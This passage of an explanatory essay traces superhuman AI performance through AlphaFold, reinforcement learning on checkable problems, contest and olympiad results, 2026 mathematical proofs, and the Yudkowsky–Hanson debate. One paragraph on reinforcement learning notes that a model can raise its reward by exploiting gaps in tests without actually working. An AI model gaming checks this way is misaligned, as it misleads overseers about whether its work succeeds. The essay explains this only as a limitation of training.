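DeepMind trained the network on PDB structures released up to April 2018, adjusting it to reduce the distance between predicted and measured atom positions. The team then used it to predict about 350,000 more proteins, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new network on three-quarters predictions and one-quarter measured structures. This is the closest AlphaFold comes to self-play, and it made the network considerably more accurate. But only the measured structures could correct the network's mistakes, whereas a Go program can learn from the result of every game under the rules. The main training run took about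 11 days on 128 chip cores, far less hardware than AlphaZero used, and most of the expense was in producing the laboratory data.

### The GDT score and the 2020 result

CASP's main accuracy measure is the global distance test, or GDT_TS. It compares the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid, called the alpha carbon, between the predicted and measured structures:

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

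Here $P_1$ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 Å of their measured positions, $P_2$ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. If 70% are within 1 Å, 85% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 87.5. A perfect match scores 100. Because the score averages the percentages at all four cutoffs, a prediction with the right overall shape but imprecise details still earns a partial score.

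In CASP14, the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4, which *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* puts in the range of experimental structures. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the second-best predictions were below 60. Jumper and colleagues report a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. The gap was so large that Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said the AlphaFold team was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow". Outside the contest, AlphaFold had a median backbone error of 1.46 Å on 3,144 newer chains with no close relative in the training data.

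### What "superhuman" means without a human opponent

Morris and colleagues class AlphaFold as superhuman, but it had no human champion to beat, because people can't work out thousands of coordinates from a sequence unaided. The closest human competitors at CASP were teams of specialists who used their own judgement to improve the output of prediction programs. *Protein Structure Prediction* compares the 2020 entrants by TM-score, a measure of overall similarity that runs from 0 to 1. The best such team scored 0.74, the best fully automatic server 0.70, and AlphaFold 2 scored 0.91. Expert judgement helped a little, but AlphaFold 2's lead over the best team was about four times that team's lead over the best server. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automatic server had the best results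 on single proteins in 2024, although methods with human input had beaten servers for much of CASP's history.

The other comparison is with laboratory measurements. "Superhuman" is harder to apply here because the measurement defines the right answer, although measurements also have errors. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that, for two of three CASP14 proteins with NMR data, AlphaFold's structure fitted the raw data as well as or better than the structure the laboratory had built from them. The laboratory's structure fitted better for the third protein, which was very mobile. In 2024, comparisons with predictions also led an assessor to suggest corrections to three experimental structures.

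AlphaFold is therefore far better than anyone at predicting structure from sequence, and for most single proteins its predictions take minutes of computing and are about as accurate as a measurement. That doesn't make it more accurate than laboratories in general. GDT_TS also can't show how much more accurate a system could become once the remaining disagreement is mostly experimental error, which Kryshtafovych and colleagues think is already the case. Scores for single proteins improved slightly between 2020 and 2022 and hardly at all between 2022 and 2024, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 by then.

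### Where prediction is still weak

CASP16, the 2024 round, also tested harder problems.

| Task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | about as accurate as measurement in most cases |
| Complexes of several proteins | leading groups predicted slightly more than half to high accuracy |
| Position of a small molecule bound to a protein | AlphaFold 3's median error was just over 1 Å, with many large failures |
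| Strength of that binding | rank correlation with measurement of 0.42 |
| RNA | almost always poor when no related structure was known |
| Proteins and other molecules with several shapes | accurate new shapes for one target out of ten |

Much of this pattern follows from how AlphaFold learns. It depends on related sequences, and Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30. An antibody and the virus it attacks have no long shared history, so the network has little co-evolution to use, and its predictions of how they fit together are often wrong. Researchers have measured far fewer structures for RNA than for proteins, so there is less data to learn from.

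AlphaFold 2 also learned to output the structure most likely to appear in the PDB, which is usually a single shape. But many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and some regions have no stable shape at all. In a 2024 test on a flexible link only six amino acids long, none of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of experimental data. Single mutations are also difficult because changing one amino acid hardly alters the alignment, so the predicted shape tends to stay the same even when the mutation would stop the real protein from folding. There are exceptions, and in 2022 several groups correctly predicted a large rearrangement caused by one mutation.

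The binding results matter most for drug design. A rank correlation of 0.42 (Kendall's τ) means that the predictions correctly ranked two candidate drugs by binding strength about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The organisers then gave the participants the measured structures, and the predictions didn't improve. Even a perfect structure predictor would therefore not solve the problem of predicting binding strength.

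More recent systems have probably narrowed some of these gaps. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, reported that its new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of where small molecules bind. CASP (2026) focused its latest round, CASP17, on areas where deep learning was still failing, such as antibody complexes, RNA and flexible proteins. Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. Its system runs several prediction engines and selects among their results. The rankings compare systems with each other, so they don't establish whether the best predictions are accurate enough to replace laboratory measurements.

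More data might help more than better networks. OpenBind, a project to measure proteins with small molecules attached, aims for 500,000 structures in five years. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) describes its August 2026 release, which contained 717 structures. Laboratories can't produce training data nearly as fast as self-play can.

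*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested general-purpose models on structure prediction, using coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. The agents did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases and much worse without it. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own predictions, whereas AlphaFold's confidence score is good at identifying AlphaFold's best predictions.

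### What AlphaFold changed in the laboratory

In July 2021 DeepMind published hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, and it later expanded the database to more than 200 million. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of experiments had previously covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold is an unusually clean test of how much a superhuman component speeds up a larger open-ended process, because it is well defined, arrived suddenly, and was free.

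Hill and Stein found that laboratories determined structures experimentally at nearly the same rate after predicted structures became available to download. Researchers used the predictions as starting points for interpreting their own data, especially for proteins unlike any that laboratories had already solved. The steady rate doesn't prove that the experiments are still necessary because, as Hill and Stein point out, tenured specialists may simply prefer the work they trained for, and trust in the predictions may grow.

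To measure the effect on other research, Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with proteins that already had one, for which the predictions added little. Basic research on the newly covered proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to the others. The increase is substantial, but some of it may be work that researchers would otherwise have done on familiar proteins. Early-stage drug research showed no similar rise in the three years after the release. This result is noisy and relies on published experiments, while companies keep many of theirs private.

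Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) give a more favourable estimate in *AI in Science*. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45–49% more experimental structures than comparable structural biologists, and papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. Publication rates rose by only 2.5% for individual researchers and 5.1% for laboratories. The Innovation Growth Lab, which published the study, received support from Google DeepMind but kept control of the methods and the report.

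The two findings about experimental structures measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Hill and Stein counted the whole field's output, while Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared users with non-users. If the most productive laboratories adopted AlphaFold first, users would outperform non-users even if the tool had no effect. Hill and Stein cite evidence that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to reduce this problem, but matching can't remove differences that don't appear in those records. The field-wide count is probably the better guide to the overall effect on experiments.

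Drugs have been slower still. Isomorphic Labs, founded in 2021, raised $5 billion in November 2026 and said then that it was still moving its first drugs towards clinical trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists no AI-discovered drug with full US approval as of October 2026. The closest candidate, zasocitinib, should get a decision in early 2027, but people disagree about how much credit AI deserves for it because its developer also relied on physics-based simulation.

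A simple formula explains why a dramatic advance in one step can have a modest effect overall. If a step takes a share $s$ of a project's time, and a new tool makes it $k$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

Suppose finding a protein's structure takes one year of a ten-year drug project, so that $s$ is 0.1. Making that step instantaneous would make the project only about 1.11 times faster. Researchers would still spend the other nine years choosing the right protein, designing a safe molecule and running trials, which AlphaFold doesn't do.

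The formula leaves out projects that nobody would have started without the tool. Ryan Hill told Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, that when automation makes a task very easy, people can take on new work that they couldn't do before. The extra research on little-studied proteins is evidence of this effect, and that research could eventually be worth more than the time saved on existing projects.

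AlphaFold is also a limited guide to what a more general system would do, because it automated a single step in research. If AI made 90% of the work in a project ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole project would go about 5.3 times faster. Making that 90% instantaneous would raise the speed-up to 10, and further gains would have to come from the remaining tenth.

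## Programming contests and mathematics: general models trained on checkable answers

Unlike AlphaZero and AlphaFold, the systems that reached the top of programming contests in 2025 and proved famous open conjectures in 2026 are general-purpose large language models, from the same families that people use to draft emails and summarize reports. After the usual training on text, they get a huge amount of practice on problems whose answers a computer can check.

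### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Researchers call the practice stage *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. It starts with a model that can already write plausible solutions, many of them wrong. One round goes like this:

1. The developers choose a problem that comes with an automatic checker. For a programming problem, the checker is a set of hidden tests, which pair inputs with correct outputs that the model never sees. For a mathematics question it may be the known final answer, and for a theorem it may be a program that checks proofs.
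2. The model writes many separate attempts, including its working. It picks each *token* (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The checker gives 1 to each attempt that passes and 0 to each that fails.
4. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to write the attempts that passed and less likely to write the others.

In its simplest form, the adjustment for a problem $x$ with $N$ attempts $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$ is

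$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes attempt $y_i$, and $\bar r$ is the average score. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that attempt more likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and each failing attempt a weight of −0.25. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model can solve only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

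AlphaZero never had this supply problem, because a copy of itself is always an opponent of the right strength. A language model in this kind of training also lacks an equivalent of AlphaZero's search, so it can learn only from its own attempts that happen to succeed.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually clear demonstration of this kind of training. Its R1-Zero model received no worked solutions during this stage, only automatic checks on its output, and its score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from about 16% to more than 70%. The model also began writing much longer answers in which it rechecked its steps.

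The checker tests only the result, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether the reasoning behind it was good or bad, and a program that exploits a gap in the tests earns the same reward as one that works. The score is a *proxy measure*, meaning that it stands in for what the developers want and a model can raise it without achieving that. This matters less when the checker is very strict, which is partly why models have done so well in mathematics.

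### The contest record

Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and gives competitors a rating similar to Elo. Competitors have two or three hours to solve a handful of problems, and the site runs their programs on hidden tests with limits on time and memory. Developers usually estimate a model's rating by running it on past contests and calculating the rating a person with those results would have earned.

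| Model | Developer | Reported | Estimated Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | September 2024 | 808 |
| o1 | OpenAI | September 2024 | 1,673 |
| o3 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2,724 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Google | February 2026 | 3,455 |

GPT-4o did worse than about 90% of human competitors, while o3 did better than about 99.8%. Google reported an estimated rating of 3,455 for its model. Only a handful of active competitors were rated higher at the time, so the estimate places the model among the very best competitors but doesn't show that it beats all of them.

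OpenAI also compared special preparation with general ability, using the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. It built a version of o1 with extra training on programming and hand-written rules for choosing which of its many attempts to submit. That version finished around the middle of the field. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems without hand-written strategies, and o3 scored high enough for a gold medal.

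At the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, 139 university teams had five hours to solve twelve previously unseen problems. Each team had three students and one computer, and the best team solved eleven. Under the same time limit, OpenAI's entry solved all twelve, eleven of them with GPT-5, which was already publicly available, and the last with an unreleased model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten. OpenAI said it had not trained any model specifically for the contest.

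This was superhuman performance under the contest's rules, although the companies, unlike the student teams, could use as much computing as they liked. Contest problems also come with a precise specification and a fixed set of tests, which real software work seldom has.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematical proofs are harder to check than programs because running a proof on test cases would establish very little. For most of history the checkers were other mathematicians, who are slow and sometimes miss errors. Lean is a programming language that does the job by computer. A user writes a statement and a proof in the language, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from the axioms, from definitions or from results that it has already checked. Here is a complete Lean theorem:

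`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The part before `:=` is the statement that adding two natural numbers in either order gives the same result. The part after it is the proof, which here just applies a theorem that Lean already has. Most longer proofs also use Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics built by volunteers.

The kernel accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it or how strange it looks, but it cannot check whether the formal statement means what people intend. In Lean, for example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The statement that $(a - b) + b = a$ for all natural numbers is therefore false in Lean, since $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ gives 3. A careless formal statement can also be much easier to prove than the real problem.

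DeepMind's AlphaProof, a narrow system from 2024, used Lean much as AlphaZero had used the rules of chess. People translated that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean, and AlphaProof spent up to three days searching for each proof. Together with a geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

A year later, the systems were language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English. The Olympiad gives school students six problems to solve over two sessions of four and a half hours. Google's and OpenAI's models each solved the same five problems, just enough for a gold medal. The contest's markers graded Google's answers, and OpenAI asked former medallists to grade its own.

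Roughly one contestant in ten earned gold at the Olympiad and a few students solved all six problems, so gold isn't a superhuman result. The comparison also favoured the models somewhat. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* points out that models often write several solutions and submit the one they judge best, which is a bit like letting a group of students work separately and hand in only their best answer. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the contest happened to be a poor test that year, because the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed.

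Neither company gave much detail about how its system worked, according to *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, an article in the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models. In the forum thread *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, an outsider guessed that OpenAI's system was possibly not very specialized for contests, while Google had engineered its entry more deliberately for the task. The same uncertainty returned in 2026, when much more was at stake.

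### From contest problems to open problems

Within about a year, the models moved from school contests to questions that no mathematician had been able to answer. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration from September 2026, states that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. All 25 initial signatories had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject. They were criticizing the AI companies, so they had no reason to flatter them.

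OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. According to *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the researcher who co-built Libratus and Pluribus and now works at OpenAI, ten thousand copies of a model worked for 88 hours and wrote a total of 130 billion tokens. Patel compared this to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. Brown explained that models do better on almost any reasoning test when they think for longer. Running many copies in parallel is less efficient than letting one copy think for longer, but it avoids waiting years for an answer.

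### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, covering most broad areas of mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI had chosen the problems, giving an unreleased model about 4,000 of them, which mathematicians had posed over many decades. The humans did very little after that. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, compiled the most useful early account of the release, which gives these figures as of 10 October:

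| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems that OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a result | 372 (about 9%) |
| Of those, fully solved according to OpenAI | 63% (about 234) |
| Solved only in special cases | 27% (about 100) |
| Results with a complete Lean certificate | 42% (about 156) |
| Results that are counterexamples | 78 |
| Proofs that OpenAI had withdrawn | 3 |
| Proofs that had needed repairs | 14 |

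About four in five of these results needed a general argument rather than a counterexample. A program can sometimes disprove a conjecture by searching a vast number of cases for one that fails, so a release with many counterexamples would have looked more like Deep Blue's brute calculation.

The success rate is about 9%, or 6% if only complete solutions count. Leech and colleagues note that this is well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, though the two sets of problems may not have been equally hard. A person would find it difficult to match even the lower figure, because most mathematicians solve few famous problems in a career, almost all of them in their own field. The release also included solutions to 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics.

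One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width inside the region where they could lie. This was one of the few results that didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so it probably took much more computing than the others.

Another paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which optimization problems are too hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes the reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help, and she asked another OpenAI model to collect the key parameters from claims scattered across the text. She also described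 the central construction as completely new and bizarre, which is some evidence that the model does more than recombine familiar techniques.

The release also included the model's proof that a quantum computer with access to a suitable classical oracle (a device that answers yes-or-no questions instantly) can efficiently carry out any quantum operation. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked in 2007 whether this was possible, and most experts expected that it was not.

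Lean's kernel has checked the results with complete certificates, and they are correct as formally stated. When Leech and colleagues wrote, however, nobody had yet confirmed that all the formal statements matched the original problems. The risk of a mismatch is small for the zeta function result, because its statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition. The other 58% of the results lacked complete certificates and so depended on human review, which had barely started. One of the most important of these, a proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release.

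### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes below $x$ stays within roughly $\sqrt{x}$ of its predicted value. October's result had given a looser limit of roughly $x^{7/8}$. When $x$ is a trillion, $\sqrt{x}$ is a million and $x^{7/8}$ is about 32 billion.

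On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for a family of related functions. As late as July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a solution in the 2040s. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who regards the proof as the mathematical result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

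Alpöge did much more than OpenAI's staff had done in October. By his own account, he saw how to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards the real situation that most resembled it. From there Claude "far outpaced" him and supplied the steps that surprised him most. The proof therefore depended on two companies' models and Alpöge's guidance, and nobody has shown how far Claude would have got without him. His timeline runs from a result OpenAI announced on 6 October to the completion of the generalized proof on 16 November. Those six weeks give some idea of how quickly one AI result can become the starting point for the next.

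The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, with no accompanying paper. Maier (2026) observes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Mathematicians used Lean to settle in about a day whether this proof was correct. Without Lean, they would probably have had to set it aside, since nobody could have read it.

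The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the proof was checked. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which volunteers wrote long before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separately written proof checkers also accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

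*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes another check, run at the University of Waterloo. Lean lets users add axioms or leave steps unproved, so Rubinstein scanned every file for hidden assumptions. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results they rely on. Five days after the release, a team at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines, and that version passed the same kinds of check.

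Understanding the proof has taken longer. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said a written version was more than 250,000 pages long, then said that this was a joke and the real figure was 60,000. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with help from three companies' AI models. The 22 November draft is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves in full. Mathematicians therefore know that the theorem is true but can't yet explain why in a form that a specialist could follow.

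### What the companies have not disclosed

The day after OpenAI's October release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the company had revealed almost nothing a scientist would need to interpret it. The missing details he listed were the model's architecture, its training, its failure rate, and whether it used Lean to check finished proofs or as part of a loop of trying and correcting. He concluded that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or could just be a clever use of Lean and artificially generated training data in a field with verifiable answers, with no generality at all.

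OpenAI has given the number of problems it attempted, so the failure rate is about 91%, counting partial results as successes. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of thinking per result by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription service. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this amounts to 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. The average agent in the Navier–Stokes effort wrote 13 million tokens, so a typical October result took about as much work as one of that effort's ten thousand agents did.

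The October results are therefore unlikely to have come mainly from brute force. However, OpenAI's average covers only the results, and the model may have spent just as long on the problems it failed to solve. Adding three hours for each of those would raise the average to about 32 hours per result, which is still low.

OpenAI published many results without a complete formal proof in Lean and said it would add more formal proofs as it obtained them. This suggests that the model usually wrote an ordinary mathematical argument first and that the translation into Lean came later. If so, the model didn't need Lean to find most of these proofs, though it could still have learned to prove things by practising with Lean during training.

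OpenAI has not said what problems the model practised on, how it scored them or how much of the model's training went into mathematics. It published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and Leech and colleagues object that OpenAI calls these compressed summaries reasoning traces. Anyone can check the proof from Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge described how he and Claude found it, but his account does not cover how Anthropic trained Claude.

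Marcus's two possibilities can both be partly right. Practice on checkable problems may well be the main reason these models became so good at proofs, but they are still general-purpose models. People use Claude for many other kinds of work, so "no generality" is wrong as a description of it. OpenAI calls its model an internal frontier model and plans to release it, which also fits a general-purpose model better than a mathematics engine. A second company's model reached the same level within weeks, so the result is less likely to come from a trick specific to OpenAI.

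A narrower version of his doubt remains. The models might be superhuman only at work for which developers can build a checker, and merely good at the rest. These results can't show whether this is true, because they all come from fields with a checker. Even within mathematics, the models' abilities are uneven. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026), a mathematician who expects AI to soon surpass people at most or all of his subject, judged in September 2026 that models were arguably still behind people at building theories, asking questions and explaining results. None of those skills has an automatic score. Litt nevertheless advises his colleagues not to build their careers on the gap lasting.

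## The AlphaGo Zero dispute: does one simple method point to general ability?

AlphaGo Zero set off an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about whether a simple method that masters one field will lead to a system that masters many. They had been debating the future of AI since late 2008, first in blog posts and then on stage in June 2011. A 2013 e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collects those exchanges. Their main question was whether a single AI project could suddenly become far more capable than everyone else. Yudkowsky called this "foom" and thought it could take weeks or even hours.

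Most of Yudkowsky's case for foom concerned AI that improves itself. AlphaGo Zero didn't redesign itself, so the 2017 exchange was about the more basic question of where ability comes from. Yudkowsky thought it came mainly from *architecture*, the design of the mind or program, while Hanson thought it came mainly from *content*, the knowledge and specialized tools that many people build up over time.

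### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky made his case in the post that MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded) published in October 2017. It goes roughly like this:

1. If Hanson is right, a system gets strong in a field by absorbing a lot of knowledge and many specialized parts, which takes many teams a long time to produce.
2. Go has a large body of such knowledge. Players developed it over centuries, and experts teach it to children from an early age.
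3. AlphaGo Zero threw all of it away. It also used one neural network where the original AlphaGo had used two, and it was the strongest version yet.
4. So accumulated human knowledge didn't protect Go from a rapid gain in AI ability, and it may not protect other fields.
5. AlphaGo Zero lacked whatever makes people so general. If AI progress had to be slow and field by field even for systems with that ingredient, a system without it shouldn't have improved this fast.

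Step 4 extends the argument beyond Go, and Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. He accepted this, but pointed out that people had the same rules and still took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. Keeping Hanson's view would require assuming that the real world is full of facts that even a very fast thinker learns slowly, and that an AI couldn't quickly pick them up from people. Yudkowsky asked his opponents to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

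The contrast between centuries and three days looks different if you count games. A commenter on the forum copy of MIRI's post estimated that a serious player plays about 44,000 games in a lifetime, and that all Go players in history have played about five trillion. AlphaGo Zero needed about five million, which is a millionth of the human total but over a hundred times as many as one person plays. Other commenters added that people improve mostly by studying problems and analysing games with stronger players, so the number of games isn't very informative. A person can get good after so few games because other people have already worked out most of what there is to learn. This knowledge is what Hanson calls content, and it is very useful to a human learner even if AlphaGo Zero could do without it.

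It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the method. Another commenter calculated that AlphaZero's chips had, very roughly, 5,000 times the processing power of the computer running Stockfish in their chess match. Giving Stockfish that much power might have added 240 Elo points, more than AlphaZero's lead of about 100. Stockfish now uses a neural network, though, so neural networks help on ordinary hardware too. In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump AlphaGo represented. He asked whether neural networks had produced a noticeable jump in the strength of chess engines over time. If they hadn't, the sudden change in Go may have had more to do with Go than with AI in general.

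### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed that AlphaGo Zero was impressive, but he thought it was like many earlier tools in computer science that are simple, general and superhuman at particular tasks. A sorting program puts a million names in order faster than any person, and linear regression finds trends in data that people would miss. Even together, these tools haven't produced general intelligence. Programmers solve most problems by combining many of them, and the hard part is managing the resulting complexity. Hanson expected general AI to need a lot of this complexity. He thought the best evidence would come from systems that are already broad, and the human brain was the only good example at the time.

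AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarizes Hanson's underlying view as a belief that intelligence depends on many tools, none of them fully general. Hanson based this on the history of innovation. One team's breakthrough can sometimes transform a single product, but a country's economy grows more steadily because it combines a huge number of mostly small improvements. A Go program is like a product, while an AI that could do nearly every mental task would be more like an economy, so Hanson expected many teams to contribute to it and no team to get far ahead. He invited anyone who disagreed to collect data on software projects and show that AI breaks the pattern.

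Some readers thought Hanson was treating AlphaGo Zero as no evidence, when it was at least weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Hanson replied with an analogy to terrorism. A big attack is evidence that attacks are becoming more common, but every day without one is slight evidence of the opposite, and the record as a whole may show no change.

A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose one theory implies a breakthrough like AlphaGo Zero in half of all years, and a rival theory implies one in a quarter of all years. A year with a breakthrough favours the first theory by 2 to 1, and a year without one favours the second by 3 to 2. After four years with one breakthrough, the odds on the first theory have changed by a factor of

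$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 0.6$$

so the record slightly favours the theory that breakthroughs are rare. With two breakthroughs in four years the factor is about 1.8, and the record favours the other theory.

Hanson's reasoning is correct, but his conclusion depends on how many breakthroughs you count. Neural networks had already transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari video games, and some readers saw AlphaGo Zero as the third or fourth case in a pattern. Hanson also said that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, an estimate that now looks far too long.

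### Simple methods and broad systems

AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that a simple method can reach superhuman performance in Go without hand-built parts or human examples. But it could only play Go, so it is very little evidence that a simple method can produce one system that is good at many different things. Yudkowsky himself wrote that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI". His argument depends on the further premise that whatever makes people general is also fairly simple, and we can't learn whether that is true from a Go program.

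Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputed even the first claim. He treated a system's abilities as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing information, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. DeepMind's programmers gave AlphaGo Zero much more, including its tree search, and the former European Go champion Fan Hui co-wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper.

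DeepMind's earlier Atari system was much closer to a blank slate. It received only the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, and it had no tree search. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried this system on Go without success, although he had no direct evidence. He concluded that AlphaGo Zero mostly shows the value of building in the right structure. He also pointed out that the program was inflexible, since it couldn't play on a board of a different size without retraining, or determine whether there were more black stones than white.

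MuZero, a later DeepMind program, addresses part of this objection. *Knowledge-Integrated Informed AI for National Security* (2022) describes it as the latest step in DeepMind's effort to remove built-in knowledge from its game programs. MuZero learned its own model of how each game works, so it could plan ahead without a copy of the rules. It mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games with one algorithm, but it still relied on tree search and needed a simulator to carry out its moves and report the score. MuZero therefore strengthens the first claim but adds little to the second, because DeepMind trained it separately for each game.

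### What language models added

Language models provided the better test of the second claim. In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-founded the AI Futures Project, commented on the forum copy of MIRI's post that much of the argument also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both used the standard transformer design, and GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2 mainly because it was bigger. It could do many tasks after seeing a few examples, without extra training for each one.

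This is roughly the evidence that one of Hanson's more sympathetic readers asked for in 2017, namely AI systems becoming more capable over a long period without becoming more complex. Yudkowsky later said that his own position hadn't been extreme enough, because he hadn't expected such simple designs to generalize so well. Hanson's record on this point is poor. In 2008 he predicted that AI would be able to use Cyc, a huge database of facts that people wrote by hand in a logical language, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models instead learned from ordinary writing, without needing Cyc.

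But language models depend on human content far more than AlphaGo Zero did. They first learn from an enormous amount of text that people wrote, and choosing that text is a major part of the work. Google's PaLM 2 paper lists 18 authors for data, more than for architecture. Even R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without worked solutions, started from a model that had already learned from human text. Some narrow systems needed human examples too. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, started by learning from human games.

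Everything you need to know to play Go follows from the rules, so a program with enough computing power can work it out. You can't work out the history of China that way, so a general AI, like a person, has to learn it from people who know it.

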